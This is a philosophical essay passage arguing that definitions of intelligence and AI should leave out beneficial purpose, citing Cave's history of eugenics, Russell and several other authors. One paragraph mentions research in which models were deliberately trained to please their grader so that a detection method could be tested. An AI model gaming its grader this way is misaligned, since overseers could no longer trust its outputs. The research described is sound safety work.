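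Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, makes the case with historical examples. Aristotle held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million people. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank races. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

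A term with an ugly history can still have a neutral use. Galton also gave statisticians the word "regression", and people who use it today aren't endorsing eugenics. Cave does not claim that the history discredits all intelligence testing, and calls the idea of abandoning the word "intelligence" "quixotic". But unlike "regression", "intelligent" is still a compliment. Cave cites a US study that found fewer women and African Americans in fields that put more emphasis on brilliance. This may be partly because people still associate brilliance with white men, though the correlation alone can't establish that.

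The worst uses in Cave's history depended on inferring that more intelligent people were more deserving or fit to rule. A definition based only on skill doesn't support that inference, whereas one that made good ends part of intelligence would make it easier to draw. So his evidence seems to favour keeping ability and worth separate.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that values affect which definition of AI people choose. But people can choose a definition for moral or political reasons and then apply it to a system without first deciding whether the system is good. Toxicologists, for example, study poisons because people care about staying alive, and they can still classify arsenic as a poison without judging whether a particular poisoning was justified.

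### What counts as AI and what the field should aim for

The strongest reason to keep purpose out of the definition of an AI system is practical. A law that covered only beneficial systems would exempt the ones that most need regulating, and a company accused of building a harmful machine could argue that the machine was not AI. Officials would also have trouble classifying systems, because the same route planner would count as AI when it directed a van carrying insulin but not when it directed one carrying a bomb, even though its code had not changed.

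Researchers also need the definition to include harmful systems. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained some models to please their grader so that they could check whether their method detected such models. It would be absurd for the definition to exclude these models, since studying them is useful for safety.

Mühlhoff (2025) argues in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* that which concept of AI to use is an ethical and political question, and complains that the label already sells products and attracts funding. If "AI" also meant "beneficial", the label would be even more useful to advertisers, and every company that used it would be claiming a moral endorsement that nobody had checked.

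An aim for the field is different because it guides what researchers do next. Russell wants them to revisit search, planning, game playing and reinforcement learning and remove the assumption that the machine knows its objective. A student of route planning might then study how a planner can learn that a driver is terrified of motorways, as well as how to find the shortest path faster. Wright and Sparks say that building machines that efficiently pursue pointless ends is not necessarily progress in AI research. Someone could reasonably agree with them about the field's aim and still call those machines intelligent.

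The main objection is that people disagree about what is beneficial, and the aim will affect more people than the researchers who set it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want the public to help set it alongside experts, for instance through citizens' assemblies. This could be slow, and an assembly can be wrong. But funders and companies already decide which machines are worth building, so refusing to state an aim mostly leaves the decision with them.

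In medicine, the aim of the field is separate from the definition of a drug. The aim is health, but a substance is a drug because of what it does to the body. A doctor who poisons a patient with morphine betrays the aim of medicine, but the morphine is still a drug, which is why the law can control who gets it.

Russell calls for "a change in the definition of AI itself", but the change he describes is from one kind of field to another. As a test for individual systems, his proposal would exclude almost everything now called AI, since he says that developers build nearly all of it on the standard model. Russell himself doesn't use the term that way. When he worries about enforcement, he imagines a "Dr. Evil" who tries to take over the world and accidentally destroys it with a badly designed machine, which Russell still calls an AI system.
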